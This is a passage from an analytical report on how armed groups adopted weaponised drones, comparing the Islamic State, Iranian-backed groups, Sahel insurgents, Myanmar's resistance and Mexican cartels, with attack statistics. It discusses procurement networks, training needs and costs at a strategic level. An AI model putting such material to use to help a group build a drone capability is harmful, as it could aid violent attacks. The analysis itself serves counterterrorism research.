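Two of the six mission types on the form were attacks, and the group first killed with a drone in October 2016. Rassler infers from this that the bombing campaign followed at least a year of planning. If any drone work counts as preparation, the Danish spreadsheet extends that period to about three years, although the 2013 purchases may have been meant only for filming and scouting.

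The only whole aircraft on the Mosul lists are fixed-wing models, which look like small aeroplanes and can fly further than quadcopters. The later bombing campaign used quadcopters, which do not appear on the lists. With so few documents, this difference could be chance, but it fits the shift from home-built to ready-made aircraft that Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues describe. The brigade seems to have spent much of its early effort on aircraft that mattered less than the ones hobbyists were buying.

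Rassler also compares the drone programme with the group's rocket and mortar production. Conflict Armament Research had found central technical standards, quality inspectors and regular production reports in the factories making those weapons, and their output ran into the tens of thousands, according to The Cipher Brief's *ISIS Is Producing Weapons Like an Industrial State*. The evidence of such a system for drones is thinner, and consists mainly of the forms and of photographs of workshops, some of them crude. However, a later chapter, *The Islamic State Drone Program* by Emil Archambault and Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, describes a highly centralised operation with established structures for training, acquisition and modification.

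### The rise and fall of the bombing campaign

The first deaths came in October 2016, when two Kurdish soldiers took a downed drone back to their base to inspect it and a bomb hidden inside exploded. This trick could not work often, but in January 2017 the group released a video of quadcopters dropping small munitions on vehicles and people, and within weeks such attacks were routine.

The group's drone bombings peaked in spring 2017, during the battle for Mosul, at between 60 and more than 100 attacks a month across Iraq and Syria. The pace seems to have held until at least June, when a fighter near Raqqa told French journalists that drones bombed his side's positions 15 or 16 times a day. There were seven reported drone sightings in all of September.

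The first of these figures counts attacks and the last counts sightings. Since a drone can be seen without attacking, attacks may have fallen even more steeply than these figures suggest, unless people had also become less likely to report what they saw. Still, on 24 October 2017 one of the remaining drones set off a large Syrian army ammunition depot in a stadium in Deir ez-Zor. Archambault and Veilleux-Lepage (2020), in *Drone imagery in Islamic State propaganda*, call this arguably the group's most significant use of a drone as a weapon.

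In the summer of 2017 the group lost Mosul and was losing Raqqa. Over the same period, US aircraft destroyed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools, and killed eight commanders whom officials held responsible for obtaining, arming and distributing drones. Coalition forces also brought in more jammers and other defences. The manufacturer DJI had programmed its aircraft not to fly over much of Iraq and Syria, but the press reported this in April, and attacks near Raqqa were still frequent in June. The arrests in Spain and Denmark explain little of the decline, because they came only in late September.

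The Islamic State was using drones to scout within about 15 months of the Phantom's launch in January 2013, but it did not bomb with them regularly until roughly four years after the launch. Adoption-capacity theory predicts this order. Four years was still fast for an armed group.

### Counting the dead and injured

Military officials believed the drone bombs had killed more than a dozen people in all. Yet in February 2017 a surgeon in Mosul estimated that his hospital alone was receiving at least ten patients a day injured in drone attacks. Rassler gives both figures without trying to reconcile them.

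The figures differ partly because one counts deaths and the other injuries. The munitions were small, and their fragments wounded many more people than they killed. The surgeon was also describing one of the worst periods of the campaign, in the city where the fighting was heaviest, and the rate of ten a day may not have lasted long.

The surgeon's estimate is still hard to reconcile with the official death count. At ten patients a day, the hospital would have treated 280 people that February. If one in twenty had died, that one hospital would have had 14 deaths in a month, about as many as officials reported for the entire campaign. Either the injuries were very rarely fatal, or the surgeon's estimate was too high, or the official count was too low. Officials probably heard about dead soldiers more reliably than about civilians who died in a besieged city. The surgeon depended on patients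 to know what had hit them, at a time when mortars and rockets were also falling. Rassler writes that the bombs injured "dozens", but at that rate this hospital alone would have treated more than that within a week. The true number of injured was probably in the hundreds at least, but neither source explains its method well enough to support a better estimate.

Both figures also exclude people killed by other weapons with a drone's help. Drone crews guided suicide drivers through the streets of Mosul and helped mortar teams correct their aim. A car bomb carries far more explosive than a quadcopter can lift, so if scouting made even a few car bombs more effective, it may have led to more deaths than all the drone bombs together. Nobody has measured this, so the programme's outcome uplift remains unknown.

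### A military threat or a propaganda tool?

General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, called the Islamic State's drones the "most daunting problem" of 2016. In a speech in May 2017, he described a 24-hour period early that year when about 70 drones flew, as many as 12 of them overhead at once, and the Iraqi advance on Mosul "nearly came to a screeching halt". US jets controlled the sky, but the troops on the ground had only small arms to use against the quadcopters. The Pentagon started a $700 million programme to find better defences.

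Archambault and Veilleux-Lepage think the Islamic State's drones had limited military success and did more for the group's image. Among 19,749 pictures that the group released on the messaging service Telegram between October 2016 and December 2018, they found 524 that showed drone activity. Of these, 281 showed drone strikes and 160 showed suicide car bombings filmed from above. Most of the rest showed territory with no fighting in sight, or drones on the ground.

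The group's captions for pictures of car bombings often included the dead driver's name and a prayer, while its captions for pictures of drone strikes usually mentioned only a type of target, such as a vehicle. The authors conclude that the group cared more about showing the attack than about the damage. They read the quiet landscape pictures as a claim to statehood, because people associate control of the air with governments. The group's skill with such videos later spread to its affiliates in Africa, according to ADF Magazine's *Drones Play Key Role in Terrorist Propaganda On, Off Battlefield* (2025).

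The pictures are good evidence of what the group wanted people to see but poor evidence of how well its drones worked in combat. Every published strike hits its target, although craters in some of the pictures show where earlier bombs had missed. Waters (2018), who collected a year of these strikes, makes the same point in *Killer toys*, but he also found that some of the bombing was impressively accurate. Archambault and Veilleux-Lepage say they have no data on how the group used drones in combat, so they base their judgement that military success was limited on other accounts of the war. They accept that the drones had some effect on the battlefield.

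The case for a propaganda gain is incomplete because it rests on a count of what the group published, not on evidence of how audiences responded. Drone pictures made up less than 3 percent of the collection, and more than half of those showed strikes. Much of this material would not have existed without a working bombing campaign.

Thomas's evidence is closer to the fighting but narrower. He described one very bad day, as a commander whose forces had been caught without a defence. The Iraqi army still took Mosul, and nothing in the record suggests that drones changed the result. For a few months they were a serious tactical problem that slowed the battle and frightened people. One resident spoke of having to check the sky every second outdoors, and a count of deaths does not include such effects. The drones' propaganda value may well have lasted longer, but it remains unmeasured.

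### Failures and missing records

The group's more ambitious projects did much worse than its quadcopters. In 2015 someone using one of Sujan's false identities bought plans for a jet engine from an American company that served advanced hobbyists, apparently to build a large, fast drone. Two years later a clearance team found a finished engine of a similar type, though not built to those plans, in a Mosul hospital complex where the group had made weapons. Its condition suggested to Conflict Armament Research that technicians may have tried and failed to start it. The organisation has found no sign that a drone with such an engine ever flew.

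Also in 2015, a British front company hired contractors in North America and Asia to develop a camera system that would find and follow flying objects, possibly as the basis for an automatic anti-aircraft weapon. Some contractors became suspicious and ended their contracts early, and there is no evidence that anyone finished the system.

In both projects the group obtained codified knowledge, and even paid experts, but did not get a working weapon. The reason is less clear. The engine may have been beyond the technicians' skill, or they may have run out of time as Iraqi forces closed in.

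We know about these two failures because an engine survived and some suppliers kept their emails. Other failures must have left no evidence, since a workshop that gave up after a month would have had no product for investigators to find, and a pilot who never learned to aim would not appear in a propaganda video. The 21 Mosul documents come from one building and one year, and the researchers who analysed them think they are a very small fraction of what the group produced. Court records are biased in a different way because they cover buyers whom the police caught, mostly in countries where journalists can attend trials. The Danish and British networks may therefore look more important than they were. A middleman whom Danish reporters tracked down in Turkey had an obvious motive to deny needing couriers from Denmark, but he reasonably asked why he would have used them when he could buy drones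 locally.

The most useful missing records are the flight reports. Each report had a place to mark success or failure, so a few hundred of them would show how often missions failed and whether pilots improved with practice. Only two are known, and both record training flights.

### What held the programme back

Money was probably not the main limit. Hassan's purchases came to about $120,000 over roughly half a year, and financial papers from Mosul record thousands of dollars a month in spending on drone equipment. This was a modest expense for an organisation that governed cities, though many smaller groups could not have afforded it.

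The group also coped well with losses in its supply chain. An air strike killed Sujan in December 2015, and police arrested several of his associates in Britain and Bangladesh within days, but the bombing campaign peaked more than a year later. By late 2015 the group had also lost Tal Abyad, a border town through which smugglers had brought its goods. A drone bought from an Indian website in August 2016 still reached Tal Afar in Iraq, where investigators found it soon after it was activated that November. Conflict Armament Research concludes that the supply chains it studied did not depend on holding territory.

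Skill is harder to judge. An industry expert who looked at the group's shopping lists thought that a "sophisticated high schooler" could have put the equipment together. The group needed pilot schools, so using the equipment well took more skill than that. Foreign recruits supplied some of the expertise. A Kurdish intelligence official said that Hassan took charge of training new pilots after Turkey released him from custody in 2014, apparently in a prisoner exchange. Two Bangladeshis appear in the small set of Mosul files, although the Combating Terrorism Center had found only three in more than 4,500 of the group's personnel records. This may reflect their skills, their friendships or chance. The group also used Telegram channels to ask engineers and scientists elsewhere for technical help, so its own specialists could not answer all its questions.

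The strongest candidate is organisation, which depended on territory. By early 2014 the group already had money, suppliers, an engineer and drones in the air. Over the next three years it added workshops, trained crews, a supply of munitions and a chain of command that could send aircraft to several fronts. Rassler calls its control of territory a critical factor because it provided space, factories and captured weapons. Holding territory also put the enemy within a quadcopter's short range. The programme's decline also suggests that territory mattered more than parts. One of the men later convicted in Copenhagen kept buying components, with police listening in, until his arrest in September 2017. By then the attacks had almost stopped, and the group had lost most of the places where it could use the parts.

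The long wait before 2017 has other explanations. Quadcopters were improving every year, and the group may have had less use for small bombs before it had to defend Mosul street by street. It also lost its workshops, commanders and cities within the same few months, while its enemies were installing better defences. The timing makes a shortage of drones an unlikely cause of the collapse, but it doesn't show how much each of the other losses contributed.

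## Case comparisons of groups that got drones early, late or with a state's help

The Islamic State suffered several losses in 2017, and its history alone cannot show which of them grounded its drones. Other groups had some of its advantages and lacked others. A structured comparison examines whether each group had skilled people, an organisation to direct them, a supply of parts, a state sponsor and territory to work in. ISS Africa's *Drones as weapons* similarly finds that access to drones in Africa depends on outside support, territory and members' technical knowledge.

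### What Iran gave Hezbollah and Hamas

Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement that Iran arms and funds, first encountered drones when Israel used them against it. In 1992 an Israeli drone guided the air strike that killed Hezbollah's leader. In 1997 Hezbollah reportedly intercepted video from Israeli drones and used it to ambush a commando unit, killing 12 soldiers. It probably started its own drone programme soon afterwards.

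Iran supplied Hezbollah with much of what an unaided group would have had to find for itself. The aircraft Hezbollah flew over northern Israel in 2004 was probably a renamed Iranian model. Iran's Revolutionary Guards train both Hezbollah and the Houthis, and The Soufan Center's *The Use of Drones in Unconventional Warfare* treats such training as a transfer of tacit knowledge that makes more sophisticated attacks possible. Jamestown Foundation's *Reaping the Whirlwind* cites reports of a Hezbollah fleet of some 200 aircraft and an airfield in the Bekaa Valley with its own control station. Chávez and Swed found only three groups with military-grade drones (Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis), all sponsored by Iran.

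Even with this help, Hezbollah progressed slowly. In its 2006 war with Israel, it fired about 4,000 rockets but is known to have launched only about three drones, which Israel shot down. *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024) records this as the group's first armed drone attack and reports no other for eight years. During that time Hezbollah flew reconnaissance missions, including one in 2012 over Israel's nuclear research centre at Dimona.

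Hezbollah's crews may have been competent, but they faced one of the world's strongest air defences, and the group had rockets that did much the same job more cheaply. A sponsor could supply parts and training without giving the group a good reason to use drones often.

Hamas, the Palestinian group that took control of Gaza in 2007, also had Iranian help but found it harder to use. Its members were discussing model-aircraft bombs by 2003. In 2005 Israeli intelligence broke up a cell that was trying to import drone technology from the United Arab Emirates, and in 2012 Israel bombed sites where it suspected Hamas of developing armed drones. During the 2014 war Hamas sent at least two drones into Israel, which shot both down. One appeared to carry missiles, but these may have been dummies. In 2016 gunmen in Tunisia killed Mohammed Zouari, the engineer who had pioneered the programme. Most observers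 attribute the killing to Israel.

Hamas's most effective use of drones came on 7 October 2023 and relied heavily on consumer aircraft. Small drones carried explosives to observation towers, cameras and communications equipment along the Gaza border, which helped blind the Israeli army while fighters broke through. Hamas also launched 35 drones of its own design that day. It had been interested in drones for two decades and had received Iranian support for years, yet it still found an important use for aircraft anyone could buy. Surprise probably mattered as much as the drones, and the same attack might have achieved little against a garrison that expected it.

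Since 2018, state-sponsored groups have carried out most drone attacks. GTTAC's *Terrorist Use of Drones* (2024), from a US centre that compiles terrorism data, attributes more than 70 percent of drone attacks worldwide to groups that Iran backs. The Houthis carried out many of these attacks. Iran's help therefore did lead to large numbers of attacks, though in the two oldest programmes this took a long time.

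Yannick Veilleux-Lepage and Emil Archambault compared these three groups with the Islamic State and the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which fought Turkey for four decades. *A Comparative Study of Non-State Violent Drone use in the Middle East*, published by ICCT, a research centre in The Hague, describes five different routes to a drone programme and rejects the idea that groups follow a common course. This counts against the four-stage adoption curve, which fits the Islamic State much better than Hezbollah. They also distinguish lasting programmes from occasional use, and advise armies to ask what a group wants its drones for before judging the threat. However, like RAND's team, they chose groups that had done well, so their comparison provides little evidence about why other groups never started a programme.

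### From Boko Haram to ISWAP

In *Miniature Menace*, an article on a US Air Force website, Braun tries to explain why some groups have no drone programmes. He argues that a group needs three things before it turns drones into weapons: the ability to buy and operate them, the strength to withstand the enemy's response, and a reputation that can survive public failures. For example, he writes that Boko Haram, the jihadist organisation in north-eastern Nigeria, could have benefited greatly from drones but never built the international network needed to import them.

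The article cites news from as late as September 2019, but the claim was already doubtful by then. In November 2018 the Nigerian army had said militants were flying drones against its positions. Boko Haram pledged allegiance to the Islamic State in 2015 and split the following year. The faction that kept the Islamic State's recognition is now called Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP).

ISWAP took much longer to arm its drones than to start flying them. Lyammouri and Milnes (2026), in *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, date its first publicly documented armed drone strike to 24 December 2024, when several drones hit an army base at Wajiroko. In March 2025 ISWAP and Boko Haram fighters used drones together near the border with Cameroon. Solano (2026), in *Drone Terror Rising*, reports that ISWAP later combined drones with mortars and small arms, and that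 armed drones played a key role in four simultaneous attacks it launched on Nigerian forces in late October 2025. That December it flew three drones at once against a battalion headquarters.

Several things had changed by the end of 2024. The Islamic State's 13 trainers reached the region at about the time of the first armed strike, so their instruction is an obvious explanation. ISWAP had already belonged to an international network for nine years, so membership alone was evidently not enough. But other groups in West Africa had begun bombing from drones more than a year earlier without those trainers, so ISWAP may have been joining a regional trend. The aircraft had also become cheaper and better. The dates do not show how much the trainers contributed, and nobody has published what they taught or to whom.

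ISWAP's capability also remains modest. The conflict monitor ACLED counted only 15 attacks by ISWAP with armed drones from 2024 to mid-November 2026. Ground forces did much of the fighting in the October attacks, and there is no good estimate of what they would have achieved without air support. Still, ISWAP was using drones in coordinated attacks about six years after it seemed unable to import them.

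### Two rebel groups in Mali

Two armed groups in Mali are close to a matched pair. JNIM is al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. The Azawad Liberation Front (FLA) is a Tuareg-led separatist group. Both fight Mali's army and its Russian allies, sometimes side by side, but only the FLA has acknowledged that outsiders taught it to use drones.

JNIM was the first of these groups to start using drones, but it started badly. In September 2023, one of its quadcopters dropped two bombs on a rival militia and neither exploded, according to the Reuters investigation *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). By mid-November 2026, ACLED had recorded 187 drone attacks by the group, which had no known state sponsor.

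The FLA's spokesman told Reuters that Ukrainians trained its fighters in 2023, in a 30-day course outside Mali. About ten months later, in July 2024, the group's drone team used one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves on impact, against Russian and Malian forces at Tinzaouaten. Based on ACLED's totals, the FLA and its predecessors carried out about 48 attacks up to mid-November 2026, roughly a quarter as many as JNIM.

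The FLA attacked less often than JNIM but learned harder techniques faster. In February 2025 it used a surveillance aircraft that could lift up to ten kilograms, far more than an ordinary quadcopter. That June it hit a Russian convoy with an FPV drone carrying an anti-tank warhead, and Lyammouri and Milnes think it has had drones with fibre-optic control since July 2025. In March 2026 it sent about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp at Gao airport. Human pilots flew the drones, although press reports called them a swarm. JNIM has shown no new capability for more than a year, according to Lyammouri and Milnes.

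The difference fits the idea that instruction raises the quality of drone use more than its frequency. But JNIM's plateau may be partly a choice, because a drone that drops a bomb can return and fly again, which suits a group that wants to attack often with few aircraft. Analysts also told Reuters that JNIM had increased its one-way attacks in 2026. The groups differ in size and aims, and Corey-Boulet and colleagues could not establish whether JNIM had benefited from its ally's training. If it had, the comparison would understate the value of instruction.

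### What the war in Ukraine supplied

Ukraine's methods spread easily because its forces often use widely available products. allAfrica's *Is Africa Becoming a New Arena for Adaptive Drone Warfare?* (2026) gives the example of Chinese Mavic quadcopters, which are part of Ukraine's arsenal and cost less than $5,000. An armed group that learns how Ukrainian crews adapt and fly these drones can try the same thing without an arms factory.

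Some of the teaching has been face to face. In *Ukraine is fighting Russia anywhere it can*, Kottasová (2026) reported for CNN that about 15 Ukrainian specialists were operating in northern Mali after years of fighting Russians at home. Two of them said they trained FLA fighters and helped run operations away from the front line. One said he coordinated rebel operations remotely and that Ukrainians had helped take the northern town of Kidal in April 2026. Goxho (2026) reports that the training covers fibre-optic drones. The FLA denies that Ukrainians took a direct part in its operations, and Ukraine's foreign ministry rejects the accusation that it supports illegal armed groups.

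Press reports in late 2024 also described Ukrainian intelligence sending about 20 operators and 150 FPV drones to Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, the group that led the overthrow of Syria's government that December. The group already had a specialised drone brigade and workshops in the territory it governed, so any Ukrainian help added to a working programme.

In allAfrica's *Who Wins From Ukraine's Drones in Mali?* (2026), the analyst Sergey Eledinov argues that 15 visiting specialists cannot raise the fighters' general level of training or change the character of the war. He points out that the FLA and JNIM took Kidal together. His argument is persuasive about the war as a whole but less so about drones. The FLA needed only 18 pilots for its attack at Gao, and 15 experienced people could make a great difference to a unit of that size.

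The training probably helped the group fly drones better (task uplift), but whether it made the attacks more successful (outcome uplift) is unknown. A Russian air-defence system reportedly shot down 12 of the drones at Gao, and satellite images taken the next day showed no major damage. Footage from the Kidal offensive shows only four drone strikes, although the group may have carried out others without publishing the footage.

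The source of the drones is also unknown. Reuters could not trace either group's purchases, and experts said only that the groups bought commercial models, smuggled them into the desert and refitted them.

### Pilots, parts and weak defences

Lyammouri and Milnes tried to estimate how much preparation such attacks took. They analysed 245 incidents in seven West and Central African countries between September 2023 and early July 2026, then worked backwards using figures from Ukrainian training, adjusted for heat, dust, access to flight simulators and other local conditions. They estimated that JNIM's first bombing took about three months to prepare, and its first coordinated cross-border assault in June 2025 took about 14 months.

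The Gao attack would have required roughly 8,600 hours of training, 180 practice drones and a wider team of about 54 people. If the hours were spread evenly, each of the 18 pilots would have needed nearly 480. A 30-day course provides only 300 hours even at ten hours a day, so the rest would have had to come from later practice. These figures are modelled, and good trainees may have needed less time. Nobody outside the FLA has seen its training records.

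Lyammouri and Milnes conclude from the same analysis that the groups are probably limited more by how many drones they have than by what they can do with them. The groups have demonstrated advanced tactics but use none of them on a large scale, whereas Ukraine made an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024. Money for the aircraft is unlikely to be the main obstacle, and getting a steady supply across the desert may be harder. At $500 each, the 180 practice drones and the 25 used at Gao would cost about $100,000, not counting smuggling, batteries or repairs.

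I find their inventory argument only partly convincing, but rather than taking it whole, it helps to look at their own account of Kidal.

There they attribute the small number of strikes to shortages of operators and equipment and to reliability problems. The two shortages are linked, because a group that cannot spare drones for practice will stay short of good pilots. The available pilots seem to be improving. Lyammouri and Milnes classed about 71 percent of operators as basic in 2024 and 43 percent in 2025.

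Weak defences made this easier. Defenders used counter-drone systems in only ten of the 245 incidents. *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* (Allen, 2026) concludes that easier access to drones has given armed groups an advantage and that African governments need layered defences. The same pilots would presumably do worse against an army with layered defences, as Hezbollah did for years against Israel.

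### Volunteers in Myanmar and money in Mexico

Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, and many civilians took up arms against it. They included students, engineers and computer specialists, some of whom formed drone units such as Federal Wings. These volunteers had no state sponsor and relied heavily on donations. They bought hobby and agricultural drones, mostly Chinese, and learned from the internet and one another.

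Within about two years resistance units were regularly bombing army posts. In October 2023 an alliance of ethnic armies launched an offensive that overran many military bases, and drones played a large part in it. In April 2024 the resistance's shadow government said it had sent 29 drones against the capital, Naypyidaw. The army said it had stopped the attack and that nobody was hurt.

Myanmar is the best evidence in this group of cases that technical people can achieve a lot with codified knowledge and practice. But the volunteers there also got shelter and military training from ethnic armies, some of which had held territory for decades, and Myanmar's military had few defences against small drones at first. From 2024 the military bought large numbers of drones and jammers, while China tightened controls on supplies to the resistance, and the resistance lost much of its early advantage.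 The volunteers' skill had helped them start quickly, but they still needed a reliable supply of aircraft.

Mexico's cartels, by contrast, had plenty of money and easy access to shops but no comparable wave of technical volunteers. Police found a drone with a bomb attached in a car in central Mexico in October 2017. Braun nevertheless wrote that cartels mainly used drones for smuggling and had not carried out violent attacks with them. Mexico's defence ministry later counted five attacks with explosive drones in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first part of 2023.

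Money does not explain that timing, since the cartels were already rich in 2013. They may have seen little need for drones while guns worked well, and then copied one another as fighting over territory in states such as Michoacán grew worse. The drone attacks drove villagers from their homes, but the army did not acknowledge until August 2024 that drone bombs had killed any of its soldiers. In 2025 press reports said that Ukrainian counter-intelligence was investigating whether cartel members had joined Ukraine's foreign volunteers to learn to fly FPV drones. If they had, even rich organisations thought practical instruction was worth a long and dangerous journey.

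The Mexican figures also indicate that international datasets probably miss many drone attacks outside the Middle East. Horsey, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones*, place more than 90 percent of drone attacks by non-state groups in the Middle East and North Africa. Haugstvedt found 1,122 attacks worldwide in open sources. Yet Mexico's ministry alone counted 605 in less than four years, although its definition of an attack may differ.

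### Comparing the cases

The table gives the approximate time from January 2013, when the Phantom went on sale, to regular armed use, with the time from the group's own first known effort in brackets. "Regular" is a matter of judgement, so a difference of a year means little.

| Group | Skill | Organisation | Supply | Sponsor | Territory | Adoption lag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
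| Hezbollah | Iranian instruction | Strong | Iranian aircraft and designs | Iran | Secure bases in Lebanon | Not comparable (10 years from first flight in 2004 to second recorded armed attack) | Useful reconnaissance, few early attacks |
| Hamas | Own engineers, Iranian help | Strong, but under attack | Restricted by blockade | Iran | Gaza | 10 years (20) | Helped to blind border defences in 2023 |
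| Islamic State | Recruits and pilot schools | Strong until 2017 | Several buying networks | None | Large, then lost | 4 years (3) | Months of frequent bombing |
| ISWAP | Visiting trainers | Moderate | Uncertain | None, but a parent organisation | Rural areas around Lake Chad | 12 years to first armed strike (6) | 15 recorded attacks |
| JNIM | Mostly basic techniques | Strong | Smuggled commercial models | None known | Large rural areas | 12 years (2) | 187 recorded attacks |
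| FLA | Ukrainian training | Small specialised unit | Smuggled commercial models | Some Ukrainian help | Northern desert | 12 years (2) | Fewer but more advanced attacks |
| Myanmar's resistance | Technical volunteers | Many separate units | Chinese products, later restricted | None | Border areas and countryside | 10 years (2) | Helped to overrun bases, then lost its advantage |
| Mexican cartels | Hired or learned | Strong | Easy commercial access | None | Contested local control | 8 years (4) | Hundreds of attacks, few confirmed military deaths |

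Cases like these can disprove sweeping claims, because one clear exception is enough. The Islamic State and Myanmar's volunteers showed that a group does not need a state sponsor, and having one does not guarantee quick progress. The cartels had money but did not adopt drones early. Boko Haram governed towns in north-eastern Nigeria in 2014 and 2015 without building a drone force, so territory is not sufficient either. Territory may still be necessary for a sustained campaign, but every group in the table had somewhere to train and store equipment, so the table cannot show how a group without such a place would have done.

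Working out how much each factor contributed is much harder. Five factors that are each either present or absent can combine in 32 ways, but there are only eight groups. Organisation is a particular problem because observers often infer it, as they do learning, from results such as JNIM's 187 attacks.

The Islamic State was much faster than JNIM, the FLA or Myanmar's resistance if the lag is counted from 2013, but the later starters were at least as fast if it is counted from each group's first effort. Much of the long delay was time in which a group did not exist, saw no use for drones or had not tried to get them, so it is weak evidence of how hard drones were to master.

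Later groups could also copy earlier ones. Lyammouri and Milnes found that the gap between one Sahelian group adopting a capability and another following had shrunk to as little as two months. The Islamic State's Sahel branch made its first confirmed use of drones in January 2026, in a coordinated assault on Niger's main military airfield. This was a more ambitious start than ISWAP's, although sources disagree about whether the drones attacked or only scouted. Because trainers, videos and tactics passed between groups, the eight cases are not independent tests.

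## What statistics on armed groups and drone attacks show

Eight groups are too few to show which advantages matter in general, especially since they learned from one another. A statistical test needs many more groups, including those that never flew a drone. Chávez and Swed compiled data on 998 armed groups between 1995 and 2019 for *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption* (2023) and looked for characteristics associated with having a drone programme.

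### Which groups adopted drones

Chávez and Swed found that a group's affiliations with other armed groups were the strongest predictor of whether it adopted drones. Iranian sponsorship also mattered, and groups that attacked more intensively or trafficked drugs were more likely to pursue drones. Earlier research had given the impression that the armed groups using drones were nearly all jihadists in the Middle East who held territory and had Iran's backing.

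A ranking of predictors does not show how much difference each one makes. Suppose 2 percent of isolated groups and 10 percent of well-connected groups adopt drones. The well-connected groups are five times as likely to adopt them, but 90 percent still do not. If the rates were 20 and 60 percent, the well-connected groups would be only three times as likely to adopt drones, but the gap would be 40 percentage points instead of 8.

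How researchers define adoption also affects the result. A yes-or-no measure can put a gang that owns one quadcopter in the same category as the Islamic State. Swed (2019) explains in *Violent Non-State Actors Usage of Drone Technology* that the evidence comes from open sources. A group that used drones only for quiet scouting could therefore easily be counted as having none.

The data also begin 18 years before the Phantom went on sale, so a group that disbanded in 2005 had very few drones to adopt. If surviving groups became better connected over those years, some of the apparent effect of connections may be an effect of time, unless groups are compared within the same year. The data end before Myanmar's volunteers took up arms and before most of the cartels' drone attacks.

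### What a tie might carry

An armed group could gain skills through ties to another group, as when the Islamic State sent trainers to its West African branch. It could also get aircraft and parts, as al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen did with Houthi help, or simply have an example to imitate.

A dataset that records only whether two groups are affiliated cannot distinguish between these, or show that anything passed between them at all. Capable groups attract allies, and might have managed to use drones without their help. Allies often fight in the same war, where they face the same enemy and buy from the same smugglers. A group that already wants drones may seek out an ally who has them. Journalists also watch the affiliates of famous organisations closely, so they are more likely to notice those groups' drones.

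Dated, detailed records would be better evidence of how drone use spreads between armed groups. If connected groups pass on skills, beginners' mistakes should become rarer after instructors arrive. If they pass on parts, investigators should find aircraft from the same batches in both groups' hands. If groups imitate one another, similar attacks should follow a well-publicised success, even by groups that have no contact with the one that achieved it.

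The answer matters for AI, because a model might make up for a missing teacher but not for missing equipment.

Rossiter (2018), in *Drone usage by militant groups*, surveys how militants have used drones and puts more weight on whether a group has a use for them. He concludes that adoption depended heavily on the setting of the conflict and the group's aims, as well as on its capacity. His account makes two of Chávez and Swed's results harder to interpret. A group that attacks intensively may be better organised than others, or it may just have more need for aerial reconnaissance. Traffickers have money, but they can also use aircraft to carry goods across borders, a use most insurgents lack.

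*The Logic of Terrorist Use of Unmanned Aerial Systems*, by Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues, also lists network ties among the factors that help terrorists adopt drones, along with easy access and training. It reviews existing research, so it does not independently confirm the statistical result. Its list of barriers is more informative. It includes the skill needed to convert a drone, access to munitions, the small damage each drone does and the risk to the operator, but not the difficulty of buying the aircraft.

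### Targets and interceptions

Counts of attacks can show what groups did with drones once they had them. Haugstvedt counted 1,122 attacks between 2006 and 2023, including 431 by the Houthis and 257 by the Islamic State. These two groups account for 61 percent of the total, so any average from these data mostly describes them.

About half of the attacks, 50.5 percent, were aimed at military targets, down from 57 percent in a 2020 study by Haugstvedt and a colleague. The decline is largely due to missing information rather than a move towards civilian targets. The share of attacks with an unknown target rose from 16.8 to 24.6 percent, mainly because defenders shot down more drones before anyone could tell where they were going. Among attacks with a known target, the military share barely changed, from about 69 to 67 percent. Lyammouri and Milnes found that 69 percent of incidents in the Sahel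 struck fixed installations such as bases and militia camps.

Interceptions increased much more. Defenders intercepted 21 percent of the 440 attacks in the earlier study and 37.3 percent of those in Haugstvedt's full set. If he coded the older attacks in the same way both times, defenders stopped nearly half of the attacks he added. This fits Rossiter's expectation that armies and militants would keep adapting to each other. However, many of the later attacks were Houthi launches against states and warships with air defences, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a quadcopter over a village militia's camp would be intercepted.

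### Who is behind the global rise

The best-known statistics on drone attacks include attacks by governments. Using ACLED data, the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026* (2026) reports that drone strike events rose about 115-fold, from 364 in 2018 to over 42,000 in 2025, and that 565 groups carried out at least one attack in that period. The 565 include militaries, according to *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* (2026) on the institute's Vision of Humanity website.

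Most of the rise comes from the war between Russia and Ukraine. The two countries account for about four in five events since 2018. If they had the same share in 2025, about 8,400 events took place elsewhere. Ukraine's share was higher in 2025 than in the period as a whole, so the number elsewhere may have been nearer 5,000. On these assumptions, events outside that war rose between 14-fold and 23-fold, but they include strikes by the armies of Israel, Sudan and Myanmar.

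The timing of the increase also suggests that governments drove it. *Drones are Changing How Wars Harm Civilians* (Just Security, 2025) reports an analysis of ACLED's data by the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which found 4,525 drone attacks in 2023 and 19,704 in 2024. If the two analyses counted attacks in the same way, more than half of the increase since 2018 came in 2025, as Ukraine and Russia flew very large numbers of drones.

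Armed groups make up most of the users but launch few of the attacks. In December 2025, ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) reported that 469 non-state groups had attacked with drones in the previous five years. That is 83 percent of the institute's 565, although the periods differ. Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drone Operations & Related Supply Chains* (2026) reports that researchers at NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre, identified 221 drone attacks by Mexican cartels, roughly 13 percent of the worldwide total for groups that the United States designates as terrorist. That implies about 1,700 attacks by all such groups over five or six years. ACLED's data contain some 66,000 events for 2023 to 2025 alone, so designated groups probably carried out less than 3 percent of drone attacks in recent years. This figure leaves out Myanmar's resistance and other groups without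 the designation.

Drones also seem to play a part in only a small share of armed groups' own attacks, though the available totals allow only a rough estimate. ACLED recorded more than 185,000 violent events in 2025, and government forces took no direct part in about 48,000 of them. Even if armed groups had launched all 8,400 drone strikes outside the Russia-Ukraine war, those strikes would equal about a sixth of the 48,000, which excludes the groups' clashes with soldiers and police. The 1,700 attacks by designated groups average about 300 a year, or less than 1 percent of the 48,000. The true share is probably closer to the lower figure, because armies launched many of the 8,400 strikes.

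Drones also seem to feature in only a small share of ISWAP's attacks. The group carried out 92 attacks in 2025, by the Global Terrorism Index's count. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) reported that ACLED had recorded only ten drone attacks by the group up to March 2026. Even if all ten took place in 2025, drones featured in only about one in nine of that year's attacks.

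### Deaths per attack

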